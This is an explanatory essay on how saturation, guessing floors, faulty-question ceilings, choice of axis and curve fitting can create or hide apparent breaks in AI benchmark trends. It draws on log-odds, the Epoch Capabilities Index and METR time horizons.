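# Telling real breaks in AI benchmark trends from effects of saturation and choice of axis

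## What counts as a break in a benchmark trend

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to successive models. A model's score is the share it gets right. Plotting scores against model release dates gives a benchmark trend, which forecasters extend to estimate what later models will be able to do. A break is a point where the trend departs from its earlier course. Some breaks reflect a change in how fast AI is improving, while others are artifacts of the measure, the axis, the choice of models or the fitted curve.

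Suppose that a developer releases four models at equal intervals, each exactly ten points better than the last on the general ability scale kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts scores of 4%, 25%, 72% and 96% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The gains are 21, 47 and 24 percentage points, so on an ordinary plot the line climbs slowly, shoots up at the third model and then slackens. Anyone who saw the plot when the third model came out would suspect a breakthrough, even though the models improved at a steady rate. If the vertical axis shows the log-odds of each score, which stretches out the two ends of the percentage range, the four points lie on a straight line.

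Mistaking one kind of break for the other can move a forecast by years. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated how long a software task leading models could complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. The best model's limit was about 50 minutes, and the limit had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though perhaps faster in 2024. Tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, were then about 7.6 doublings away. Reaching them would take four and a half years at seven months per doubling, but two and a half at four months, the faster pace that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites for 2024.

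Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains a threshold for stronger safeguards that depends partly on capabilities advancing at double their earlier rate. In November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had, citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A jump that disappears when the axis changes would be a bad reason to trigger such safeguards, and a badly chosen axis could also hide a real doubling.

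### Scores, their limits and log-odds

Many benchmarks have a floor, which is the score a model would get by guessing. On a test with four options per question, the floor is 25%. The ceiling is the highest score a model can get despite faulty questions. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model scores only about 95%. Near the ceiling, scores flatten and the benchmark no longer separates a good model from a better one. This flattening is called saturation. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

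A benchmark's discrimination is how steeply its score rises with a model's ability. It is high only for models whose ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. Far from that level, models that differ in ability can get nearly the same score. OpenAI's o3 is clearly stronger than its predecessor o1, yet both would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. Similarly, the early language model GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

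Log-odds undo much of this compression. For a success rate p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

In log-odds, a rate of 12% is about −2, 50% is 0, 88% is about +2 and 98% is about +4. The increases from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% are therefore about equal in log-odds, although the first is 38 percentage points and the second is only ten. The four ARC-AGI scores above become −3.2, −1.1, +1.0 and +3.1, a gain of 2.1 each time.

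The conversion to log-odds assumes a scale from 0 to 1. If a benchmark has a different floor or ceiling, an analyst can first subtract the floor from the score and divide the result by the distance between floor and ceiling, as Epoch AI did for one of its indices in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%, or zero in log-odds.

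### Two measures of capability

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many of them. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, which is its discrimination. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1. A curve with this job, converting the gap between ability and difficulty into a success rate, is a link function. When C equals D the model should score 50%. Taking log-odds of both sides leaves α(C − D), a straight line in C, which is why the opening series straightened out.

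Epoch AI illustrates the slope with ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. The formula gives the following expected results for the four models from the opening.

| Capability (ECI) | ARC-AGI score | ARC-AGI log-odds | WeirdML score | WeirdML log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
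| 130 | 4% | −3.2 | 23% | −1.2 |
| 140 | 25% | −1.1 | 39% | −0.4 |
| 150 | 72% | +1.0 | 59% | +0.4 |
| 160 | 96% | +3.1 | 76% | +1.2 |

On WeirdML, the same models' scores rise by 16, 20 and 17 points, which does not look like a breakthrough.

Epoch AI cannot observe C, D or α directly, so it estimates all three together from the scores. In the original version, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted the data without release dates or information about how developers had built the models, so a steady rise in the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Epoch AI fixes the arbitrary units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only distances on the scale are meaningful.

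METR's time horizon starts from tasks that people have also done. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original set, which Kwa and colleagues describe, they ran from single steps of a second or so to projects of around 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, for example, and rewriting a trading program for graphics processors takes eight hours. For most tasks METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages their successful times; for the rest it relies on estimates. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, slightly simplified, the curve is

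ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

where t is the human time for a task, p the model's chance of completing it, and a and b are numbers fitted for that model. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. There the left side is zero, so log₂(h) = a/b, and the equation becomes

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

METR's time-horizon model has the same form as the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the time a task takes people in place of difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR measures it by human completion time.

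GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing every task near that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly five times shorter than at 50%, which implies a b of about 0.6. A model with that slope would complete about 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 65% of tasks half as long.

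The method depends on difficulty rising evenly with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data and found that it holds fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Saturation is also still a problem. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the longest tasks in the set limit what can be measured, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer.

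With either measure, analysts must also choose which models to plot and what to plot them against. Most use a frontier series, which includes only models that set a new best result when released, in order of date. METR (2026) also favored frontier models when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and one of its reasons for dropping others was their distance from the frontier. The horizontal axis usually shows release date, but it can also show training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts must also decide whether to treat reasoning models separately. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and come up in most arguments about a recent break.

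### Steps, kinks, bends and regime changes

Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year. If a new model arrives 5 points above the line and the index then goes on rising by 10 a year, the trend has a step, a sudden change of level. If the index starts to rise by 20 a year from some date, the trend has a kink, a sudden change of slope. If the yearly gain creeps up from 10 to 12 to 14, the trend has a bend, gradual curvature with no single date of change. With y for the index, t for time and t₀ for the date of change, simple versions are:

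- step: y = a + bt, plus a constant s from t₀ onwards
- kink: y = a + bt, plus k(t − t₀) from t₀ onwards
- bend: y = a + bt + ct²

Steps, kinks and bends lead to different forecasts. After the 5-point step, the index stays half a year ahead of its old trend. After the kink, its lead grows by a year every year. A bend is harder to extrapolate because curves that nearly match over past data can diverge quickly afterward.

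A step and a kink can also occur together, and a handful of points may not be enough to tell how much each contributes. In November 2026, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, using several selections of models and several trend lines. dprkay accepted METR's case against a jump alone. But a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the points quite well. That lasting speed-up is noticeably smaller than the doubling METR reported.

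Steps, kinks and bends are shapes in plotted data. A regime change is a change in the process behind the data, in which capability begins to grow at a different rate or to depend differently on inputs such as training compute. These shapes can appear without a regime change, and a regime change can occur without producing them. A developer that holds back a strong model for six months and then releases it produces a step, even if its research went at the usual speed. If the rate of progress doubled while every benchmark in use was close to its ceiling, the plots would not show the change. Anthropic's policy reflects this distinction, with separate requirements for a doubled rate and a plausible link to the automation of research.

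A break in a trend is a departure from an assumed curve on a particular axis, so the claim that a trend broke has no definite meaning until both are specified. METR's time horizons depart from a straight line almost everywhere if the axis is in hours. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line means steady doubling, which METR found fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a constant yearly gain did. The choice of index matters as much. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put Anthropic's Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's own version of the index the same model amounted to about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and more tasks that require a model to act on its own. If so, both results can be right, with Mythos breaking the trend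 only on Anthropic's version.

False breaks have four main sources:

- Because scores have a floor and a ceiling, models that improve steadily seem to take off as they reach a benchmark's difficulty and to stall once they have passed it.
- The axes can create a break by themselves: horizons that grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, the figures Globaia gives, look on a scale of hours like "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything", in the words of an entrepreneur whom Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes, and on a logarithmic scale much more like a steady climb.
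- The selection of models can change the slope, as it did when METR arrived at a faster pace for Anthropic than Anthropic itself had, mainly, by Globaia's account, because METR included newer models that the company had not released.
- A fitted curve that allows for a break will often find one: when Ho and colleagues ran their test for accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it reported one in 38% of cases on average.

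## Why bounded scores follow S-curves

If models keep improving, a score with a floor and a ceiling has to start flat and end flat. The curve's shape in between depends on how hard the questions are and how many things a model must get right to answer each one. Either factor can make steady progress look sudden.

### How the spread of difficulty sets the slope

If a model answers every question easier than some level C and fails every harder one, its score is the share of questions with a difficulty below C. As C rises at a constant rate, the score rises quickly where there are many questions of similar difficulty and slowly where there are few. A benchmark with most of its questions in the middle of its difficulty range and a few at either end therefore produces an S-curve. If all the questions fell between 145 and 147 on Epoch AI's scale, the score would rise from 0 to 100% over two points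 of capability. If the same questions were spread evenly from 126 to 166, each point of capability would add only 2.5 percentage points.

Real models have no such sharp limit, since they sometimes fail easy questions and solve hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, therefore write the score as an average:

score = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ))/n

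where z₁ to zₙ are the difficulties of the n questions and s(z) is the model's chance of success at difficulty z. A gradual fall in s rounds off the corners of the curve, but a wider spread of difficulties still makes it shallower. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope α in their formula this way, as reflecting how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If so, ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, against 0.08 for WeirdML, means that its puzzles are closer together in difficulty.

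A single logistic curve simplifies this average by assuming that the difficulties are spread symmetrically around one peak, but it fits reasonably well. In Ho and colleagues' original data, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

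On many benchmarks, though, capable models soon solve most of the questions but take much longer to solve a small, hard tail, a pattern described in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). The score on such a benchmark rises quickly and then slowly, even if the models improve at a constant rate. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a related effect when models get repeated attempts. In theory, extra attempts bring exponential gains on any one question, but gains across a whole benchmark follow a much slower power law because some of the questions are extremely hard. The curve for a benchmark can therefore have a different shape from the curve for every question in it.

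### Steady progress at one log-odds unit a year

Suppose that the log-odds of the best score on a benchmark rise by exactly one unit every year, starting from −4.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | +1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | +2 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | +3 | 95% | 7 |
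| 8 | +4 | 98% | 3 |

A forecaster who fits a straight line to the first three scores gets a slope of about 5 points a year. The line predicts 26% for year 5, when the true score is 73%, and doesn't reach 90% until well into year 17. An exponential fit predicts scores that are too high. The early scores multiply by about 2.6 each year, and continuing at that rate would give 79% in year 4 and about 200% in year 5.

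A straight line fits the scores from years 3 to 5 perfectly, rising by 23 points a year, and passes 100% in year 7. The actual score that year is 95%, so someone who trusted the line will conclude that progress has slowed. By year 8 the yearly gain is down to 3 points, the same as in year 1, which makes the field look stagnant even though the models are still cutting their errors by more than half each year. The share of wrong answers fell from 12% in year 6 to 5% in year 7 and 2% in year 8.

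*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports a regression in which a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of this flattening, while task format had no strong effect.

The table also implies that if one test is simply a harder version of another, with the same slope, each model's log-odds should drop by the same amount on the harder test. The drop in percentage points should be small for models scoring near either end of the scale and large for those in the middle. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six AI systems on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The difference between the tests looked roughly constant in log-odds but not in raw scores. This is consistent with the S-curve, though the sample is small.

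Forecasters who expect an S-curve can fit one to past scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of doing so on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and checking it on newer ones. An S-curve fitted straight to release dates missed the frontier scores by about 12 points (root mean square). The error fell to about 8 points when they first fitted a straight line from dates to a general measure of ability and then an S-curve from ability to score. In February 2025 they used a similar two-step method to forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would be 87% in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score was 80.9% by February 2026. The forecast assumed that a perfect model would score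 100%, which OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests may have been too high.

### Clusters, gaps and false breakthroughs

Log-odds turn the table into a straight line because the example uses a single logistic curve. They don't produce a straight line if the questions fall into groups of very different difficulty. Suppose ability again rises by one unit a year, but half of the questions are at the level models reach in year 2 and the other half are at the level they reach in year 10. The scores from year 0 to year 12 are then 6, 13, 25, 37, 44, 48, 50, 52, 56, 63, 75, 87 and 94%.

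Between years 4 and 8 the score gains only 12 points, and commentators might well announce that the models have stopped improving. It then gains 31 points over the next three years, only because the models have come within reach of the second group of questions. The false plateau also appears on a log-odds axis, where the yearly gain drops from 0.9 at the start to 0.08 in the middle. To recognize it as false, an analyst would need the results for individual questions or another benchmark with questions between the two groups in difficulty.

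Sun and colleagues looked for such holes in 25 popular benchmarks. They first estimated the difficulty of every question. For most benchmarks they did this by running 12 models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times per question, and for tests of AI agents they used published results. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and found the widest stretch without a question. In eight of the 25 benchmarks, this gap covered at least a tenth of the range.

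Coverage was worst in small mathematics contests, where the widest gap was 22% of the range for AMC23 (40 questions) and 18% for AIME24 (30 questions). But having more questions doesn't guarantee good coverage. HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, had a gap of 16.5%, compared with 3% for ZebraLogic, which has 1,000 logic puzzles.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a benchmark can completely miss an improvement that fits inside its widest gap in difficulty. A model might go from solving none of the problems at that level to solving all of them, and its score would stay the same however often the testers repeated the run. This worst case requires an improvement confined to one band of difficulty, as might happen if a developer trained a model on problems of just that level. It can't happen under the logistic model that Sun and colleagues used to estimate the difficulties. There,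 greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so a gap slows the score's rise but doesn't stop it.

A gap in question difficulty also has to be fairly wide to slow the rise in scores. With two equal groups of questions and logistic curves, the rise slows between the groups only if they are more than about 2.6 log-odds units apart. Because the difficulties were rescaled, we can't tell how many units each real gap spans. If AMC23's difficulties covered ten units, its widest gap would be about two, which is probably too narrow to cause a plateau on its own. So the 2026 results are stronger evidence that benchmarks can miss local gains than they are that gaps explain the plateaus in frontier scores.

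New questions can narrow the gaps. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to a target difficulty, and people checked the final choices. Across eight benchmarks, adding three questions cut the combined size of the three widest gaps by 21 to 39%.

### Answers that need many correct tokens

An S-curve can also arise when all the questions are equally hard. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, measures how much probability it fails to give to the right token. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, build on this in three steps:

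- If L is the loss left over after subtracting the part that no model could remove, the chance of getting one token right is about e^−L.
- If an answer needs T correct tokens and each succeeds independently, the chance of getting them all right is (e^−L)^T = e^−LT.
- Loss falls as a power of training compute, L = A·C^−α, so accuracy = exp(−A·T·C^−α).

Here C is compute, not capability, and A and α are constants that describe how fast loss falls. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the formula gives a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises more abruptly than it levels off. Suppose a small model has an LT of 4, which means an accuracy of 2%. As developers repeatedly halve the loss, accuracy rises to 14, 37, 61, 78, 88 and then 94%. Every halving takes the same multiple of compute, which Fogelson and colleagues estimate at roughly 90. The curve is steepest at 37% accuracy, whereas a logistic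 curve is steepest at 50%, so converting accuracy to log-odds doesn't quite straighten it. The first three halvings add 2.1, 1.3 and 1.0 to the log-odds.

Longer answers move the curve along the axis without changing its shape. If T doubles, a model needs half the loss to reach the same accuracy, which again takes about 90 times the compute. Scores on two benchmarks that test the same skill, one with short answers and one with long answers, could therefore start rising sharply years apart.

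The derivation is an idealization, as Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, although many answers can be worded in several ways and a reasoning model can correct its mistakes. It also leaves out differences in difficulty between questions.

The formula nevertheless fits controlled experiments well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple arrived at the same form by trying alternatives in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. A simple power law for accuracy didn't fit, because it can only flatten as compute grows, while scores on some benchmarks first curved upward. A power law for the negative logarithm of accuracy could fit the whole S-curve. They fitted it to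 the smaller runs and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points.

They compared this with a more flexible formula that includes a break, where the trend changes slope at some amount of compute. It has six adjustable numbers per benchmark instead of two. It did better on six benchmarks and worse on the other six, with an average error of 2.5 points. On these tests, allowing for a break did not improve accuracy overall.

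But their success doesn't confirm the token argument. Six of the 12 benchmarks are multiple choice, so the model doesn't have to get a long chain of tokens right. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, where the argument should apply best. Krajewski and colleagues don't propose a mechanism and leave open whether the shape comes from a mixture of question difficulties. They also warn that scores on benchmarks combining different kinds of task can still look step-like, as in the example with two groups of questions.

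### What floors and ceilings do to log-odds

The next table shows the scores that the same steady progress of one unit a year would produce on two benchmarks with ranges narrower than 0 to 100%. One has a guessing floor of 25%, and the other has a ceiling of 90% because a tenth of its questions are faulty.

| Year | True log-odds | Score with 25% floor | Uncorrected log-odds | Score with 90% ceiling | Uncorrected log-odds |
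|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 26% | −1.0 | 2% | −4.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 34% | −0.7 | 11% | −2.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 63% | +0.5 | 45% | −0.2 |
| 6 | +2 | 91% | +2.3 | 79% | +1.3 |
| 8 | +4 | 99% | +4.3 | 88% | +2.0 |

With the floor, two years of progress add less than 0.4 units early on and 2.0 later, so the trend seems to accelerate. With the ceiling, the trend seems to slow, because the uncorrected log-odds can never rise above ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, however good the models become. Switching to log-odds to remove false bends therefore introduces two new ones unless the analyst corrects for the floor and ceiling.

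Rescaling each score first, as described earlier, removes both bends:

corrected score = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The first benchmark's 34% in year 2 becomes 12%, and its log-odds return to −2. The floor and the ceiling are hard to know, however. Dividing 100% by the number of options gives only a rough floor. Krajewski and colleagues measured the floor by training ten tiny models on very little compute, and got 29% for ARC-Easy and 21.5% for ARC-Challenge, two school science tests that mostly offer four options. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above the floor, because their noise disturbed the fit.

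Ceilings are harder to determine because a benchmark can have ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines all three kinds of defect and reports invalid questions that other researchers' revisions had missed in GSM8K and in MMLU's high-school mathematics section. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken.

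Faulty questions also lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, since a weak model would have failed most of them anyway. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects. They confirmed 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. On the resulting version, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. On items where the original question or answer had been wrong, the models gained 30 to 40 points.

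Estimating the ceiling directly from such an audit is risky, as SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI observed that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the cause was the models or the benchmark. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests. If no model could pass those tasks, the ceiling would be about 84%. The six months of progress would then be a gain of 1.2 log-odds units instead of 0.35, and the apparent slowdown could easily have been an acceleration.

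That ceiling was far too low. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports Anthropic's figure of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. A model may pass a test that rejects many correct solutions, either by happening to write one the test accepts or by having seen one in training. With a ceiling of 84%, the corrected score would be above 100% and its log-odds would be undefined. When scores are close to an assumed ceiling, an error of a few points in that ceiling can create or erase an apparent change of pace. A late slowdown or spurt is therefore weak evidence of a real change unless it appears across the plausible range of ceilings.

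### Which curve fits frontier scores

Analysts can also try to infer the type of curve and its ceiling from the data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted logistic curves, Gompertz curves and straight lines to the best score to date on five benchmarks. The comparison uses AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, but a difference of less than about 2 is usually too small to favor one curve over another. The table shows how far each curve's AIC is above the lowest for that benchmark, so the best curve has a value of 0.

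| Benchmark | Best form | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Linear | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Logistic | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 94% |
| GSM8K | Linear | 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | none |
| MATH | Linear | 9 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0 | none |
| HumanEval | Gompertz | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | Logistic | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 92% |

Only two of these comparisons have a clear result. A straight line has a much better AIC than the S-curves on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a much worse one on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The AICs of the logistic and Gompertz curves never differ by more than 1.3, which is too little to choose between them. Even the GPQA Diamond result is uncertain, because both S-curves have four adjustable parameters and there are only eight points. The standard small-sample correction would raise their AICs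 by 24 relative to the straight line's, more than the logistic curve's lead of 12.9.

The cases where a straight line fits better are weak evidence against S-curves, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In the example of one unit a year, the scores from 27% to 73% fall exactly on a line. The 130 experiments at Apple test the shape better because they have many more points and a consistent training method, although they use small models and mostly easy benchmarks.

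Fitted ceilings are even less trustworthy than fitted shapes. The 104% ceiling fitted for HumanEval is impossible. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the ceiling as part of their formula, they got believable values of 90 to 95% on three benchmarks, but also 78% for WinoGrande and 51% for WebQS, a test of factual questions. They judged the last two unlikely to be correct, because none of the models used in the fit had come near a perfect score. Scores provide little information about the ceiling until they have visibly begun to level off.

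GPQA Diamond had already begun to do so, and the estimate was still too low. Krakauer's data run to December 2025, and the ceiling fitted to them is 92%. By September 2026, the top score was 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February, held that score. Anyone who had accepted the fitted ceiling would have concluded from a score in the low nineties that the models had nothing left to gain.

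## Choosing the vertical axis

A chart can show the same progress as raw scores, log-odds, points on Epoch AI's index or hours of human work. If each of these measures rises with ability, they all put the models in the same order. They can still differ in when they show fast progress, but only in certain ways.

### What survives a change of scale

Let y(t) be the ability of the best model at time t on some scale, and suppose that y has a kink at t₀, where its slope changes from m₁ to m₂. Let g be a smooth, increasing function that converts this scale into another, so that z = g(y). By the chain rule, the slopes on the new scale are

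- just before t₀: g′(y₀)·m₁
- just after t₀: g′(y₀)·m₂

where y₀ is the ability at t₀ and g′ is the slope of the conversion, which must be above zero there. The same factor multiplies both slopes, so their ratio is still m₂/m₁. If the slopes were equal before the conversion, they are equal after it, and if they differed, they still differ. A smooth rescaling can therefore neither create a kink nor remove one. A step also survives, although its size changes.

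The proof assumes that the conversion from ability to score has no corners and stays the same over time. If a test suite's score rises faster with ability on its hard tasks than on its easy ones, the conversion has something close to a corner where the two sets meet, so steady progress can look like a kink in the trend. The conversion may also change when an index's maintainers add new kinds of benchmark.

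Average slopes do change, because g′ takes different values away from t₀. So does curvature:

z″ = g′(y)·y″ + g″(y)·(y′)²

The second term can bend a straight trend, and it can straighten or reverse an existing bend. Suppose the best time horizon in five successive years is 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 hours. The yearly gain grows from 3 hours to 9, so progress appears to accelerate. But it appears to slow down if the gains are counted in doublings, which fall from 2.0 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that progress is gradually accelerating means little without naming the scale.

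Only conversions that shift and stretch the scale, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserve every ratio of slopes, including ratios of average slopes. Epoch AI chose the two anchor models that set its index's units arbitrarily, but a different pair would only shift and stretch the scale, so a doubled rate would still be a doubled rate.

### A doubling that looks like a slowdown

Suppose the log-odds of the best score on a benchmark rise by 1 unit a year up to some date and by 2 units a year afterward. An analyst compares the raw score's average growth in the two years before that date with its average growth in the two years after.

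If underlying progress accelerates when the score is 12%, the score rises from 2% to 12% before the change and from 12% to 88% after it. Average growth increases from 5 points a year to 38, or about 7.5-fold. If the same acceleration comes when the score is 73%, the score rises from 27% to 73% before the change and from 73% to 99% after it. Average growth falls from 23 points a year to 13, which is 0.57 of its former rate, so an analyst would report a slowdown even though underlying progress had sped up.

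At the moment of the change, the raw score does show the doubling. A logistic curve rises by p(1 − p) per unit of log-odds, so at 73% the score's growth goes from about 20 points a year to 39. The error comes from averaging over a long period, as the ratio of average growth after the change to average growth before it shows:

| Period averaged on each side | Change at 12% | Change at 73% |
|---|---|---|
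| 1 month | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 5.3 | 0.96 |
| 2 years | 7.5 | 0.57 |

In principle, then, an analyst could get close to the true ratio on any axis by looking only at the weeks around the break. But a frontier series has few models in any three months, and noise in their scores would hide the difference. Analysts have to average over longer periods, which requires a scale on which steady progress appears as a straight line.

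### Log-odds as an assumption

Log-odds are that scale only if the link function is logistic. Under the Gompertz curve, which follows from answers that need many correct tokens, accuracy is p = e^−x, where x falls as a power of training compute with exponent α. The log-odds are then −x − ln(1 − e^−x). Their slope with respect to x is −1/(1 − e^−x), and x changes by −αx for each unit of log compute (the natural logarithm). Multiplying the two gives the growth of log-odds per unit of log compute:

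αx/(1 − e^−x), with x = −ln p

A Gompertz curve that rises with log compute at a constant slope α on its own scale, −ln(−ln p), has a log-odds slope of 4.65α at a score of 1%, 2.56α at 10%, 1.39α at 50% and 1.05α at 90%. If a developer multiplied compute at a constant rate, progress would be steady on the Gompertz scale but would seem to slow about 4.4-fold between 1% and 90% on a log-odds axis, with most of the false slowdown below 50%. Conversely, if the true curve is logistic, plotting −ln(−ln p) produces a false 4.4-fold speed-up over the same range.

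Experiments haven't settled which curve is right. The Apple experiments by Krajewski and colleagues favor the Gompertz form, at least for small models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes success rates during reinforcement learning with an S-curve in log compute, because the S-curve gave much more stable fits than a power law. That comparison doesn't test one S-curve against another. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to log-odds, after correcting for guessing. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the result was similar to an S-curve whose log-odds rise linearly with log compute.

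The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the same choice. Ho and colleagues started from the idea that scores rise in a straight line with capability until they hit 0 or 100%, and they used the logistic curve as a smooth approximation. They also tried the straight line itself, cut off at both ends. The two versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, with the cut-off line explaining 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%, although AIC favored the logistic curve by 18. The logistic curve makes the steps from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% equal, while the straight line makes the first almost four times as large. Because both versions predict the scores about equally well, the data can't establish whether the first step is larger.

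### Order and distance

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis argues that existing measures can show which of two models is more capable but not by how much. Measurement theory calls such measures ordinal scales. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal distances stand for equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

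Raw scores are a ratio scale for the number of questions answered correctly, but a much weaker scale for the skill behind the answers. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that the first is 50% better.

Lewis argues that converting scores into an index doesn't remove the difficulty, because the link function determines the distances between scores. Going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% as three because the formula uses a logistic curve. The index also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from a shift and a stretch. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. The assumption is a strong one, since researchers design benchmarks around the current models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models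 over ever narrower ranges of ability, scores could look as regular as before, and the slowdown would show up in the index only because of the assumed shape.

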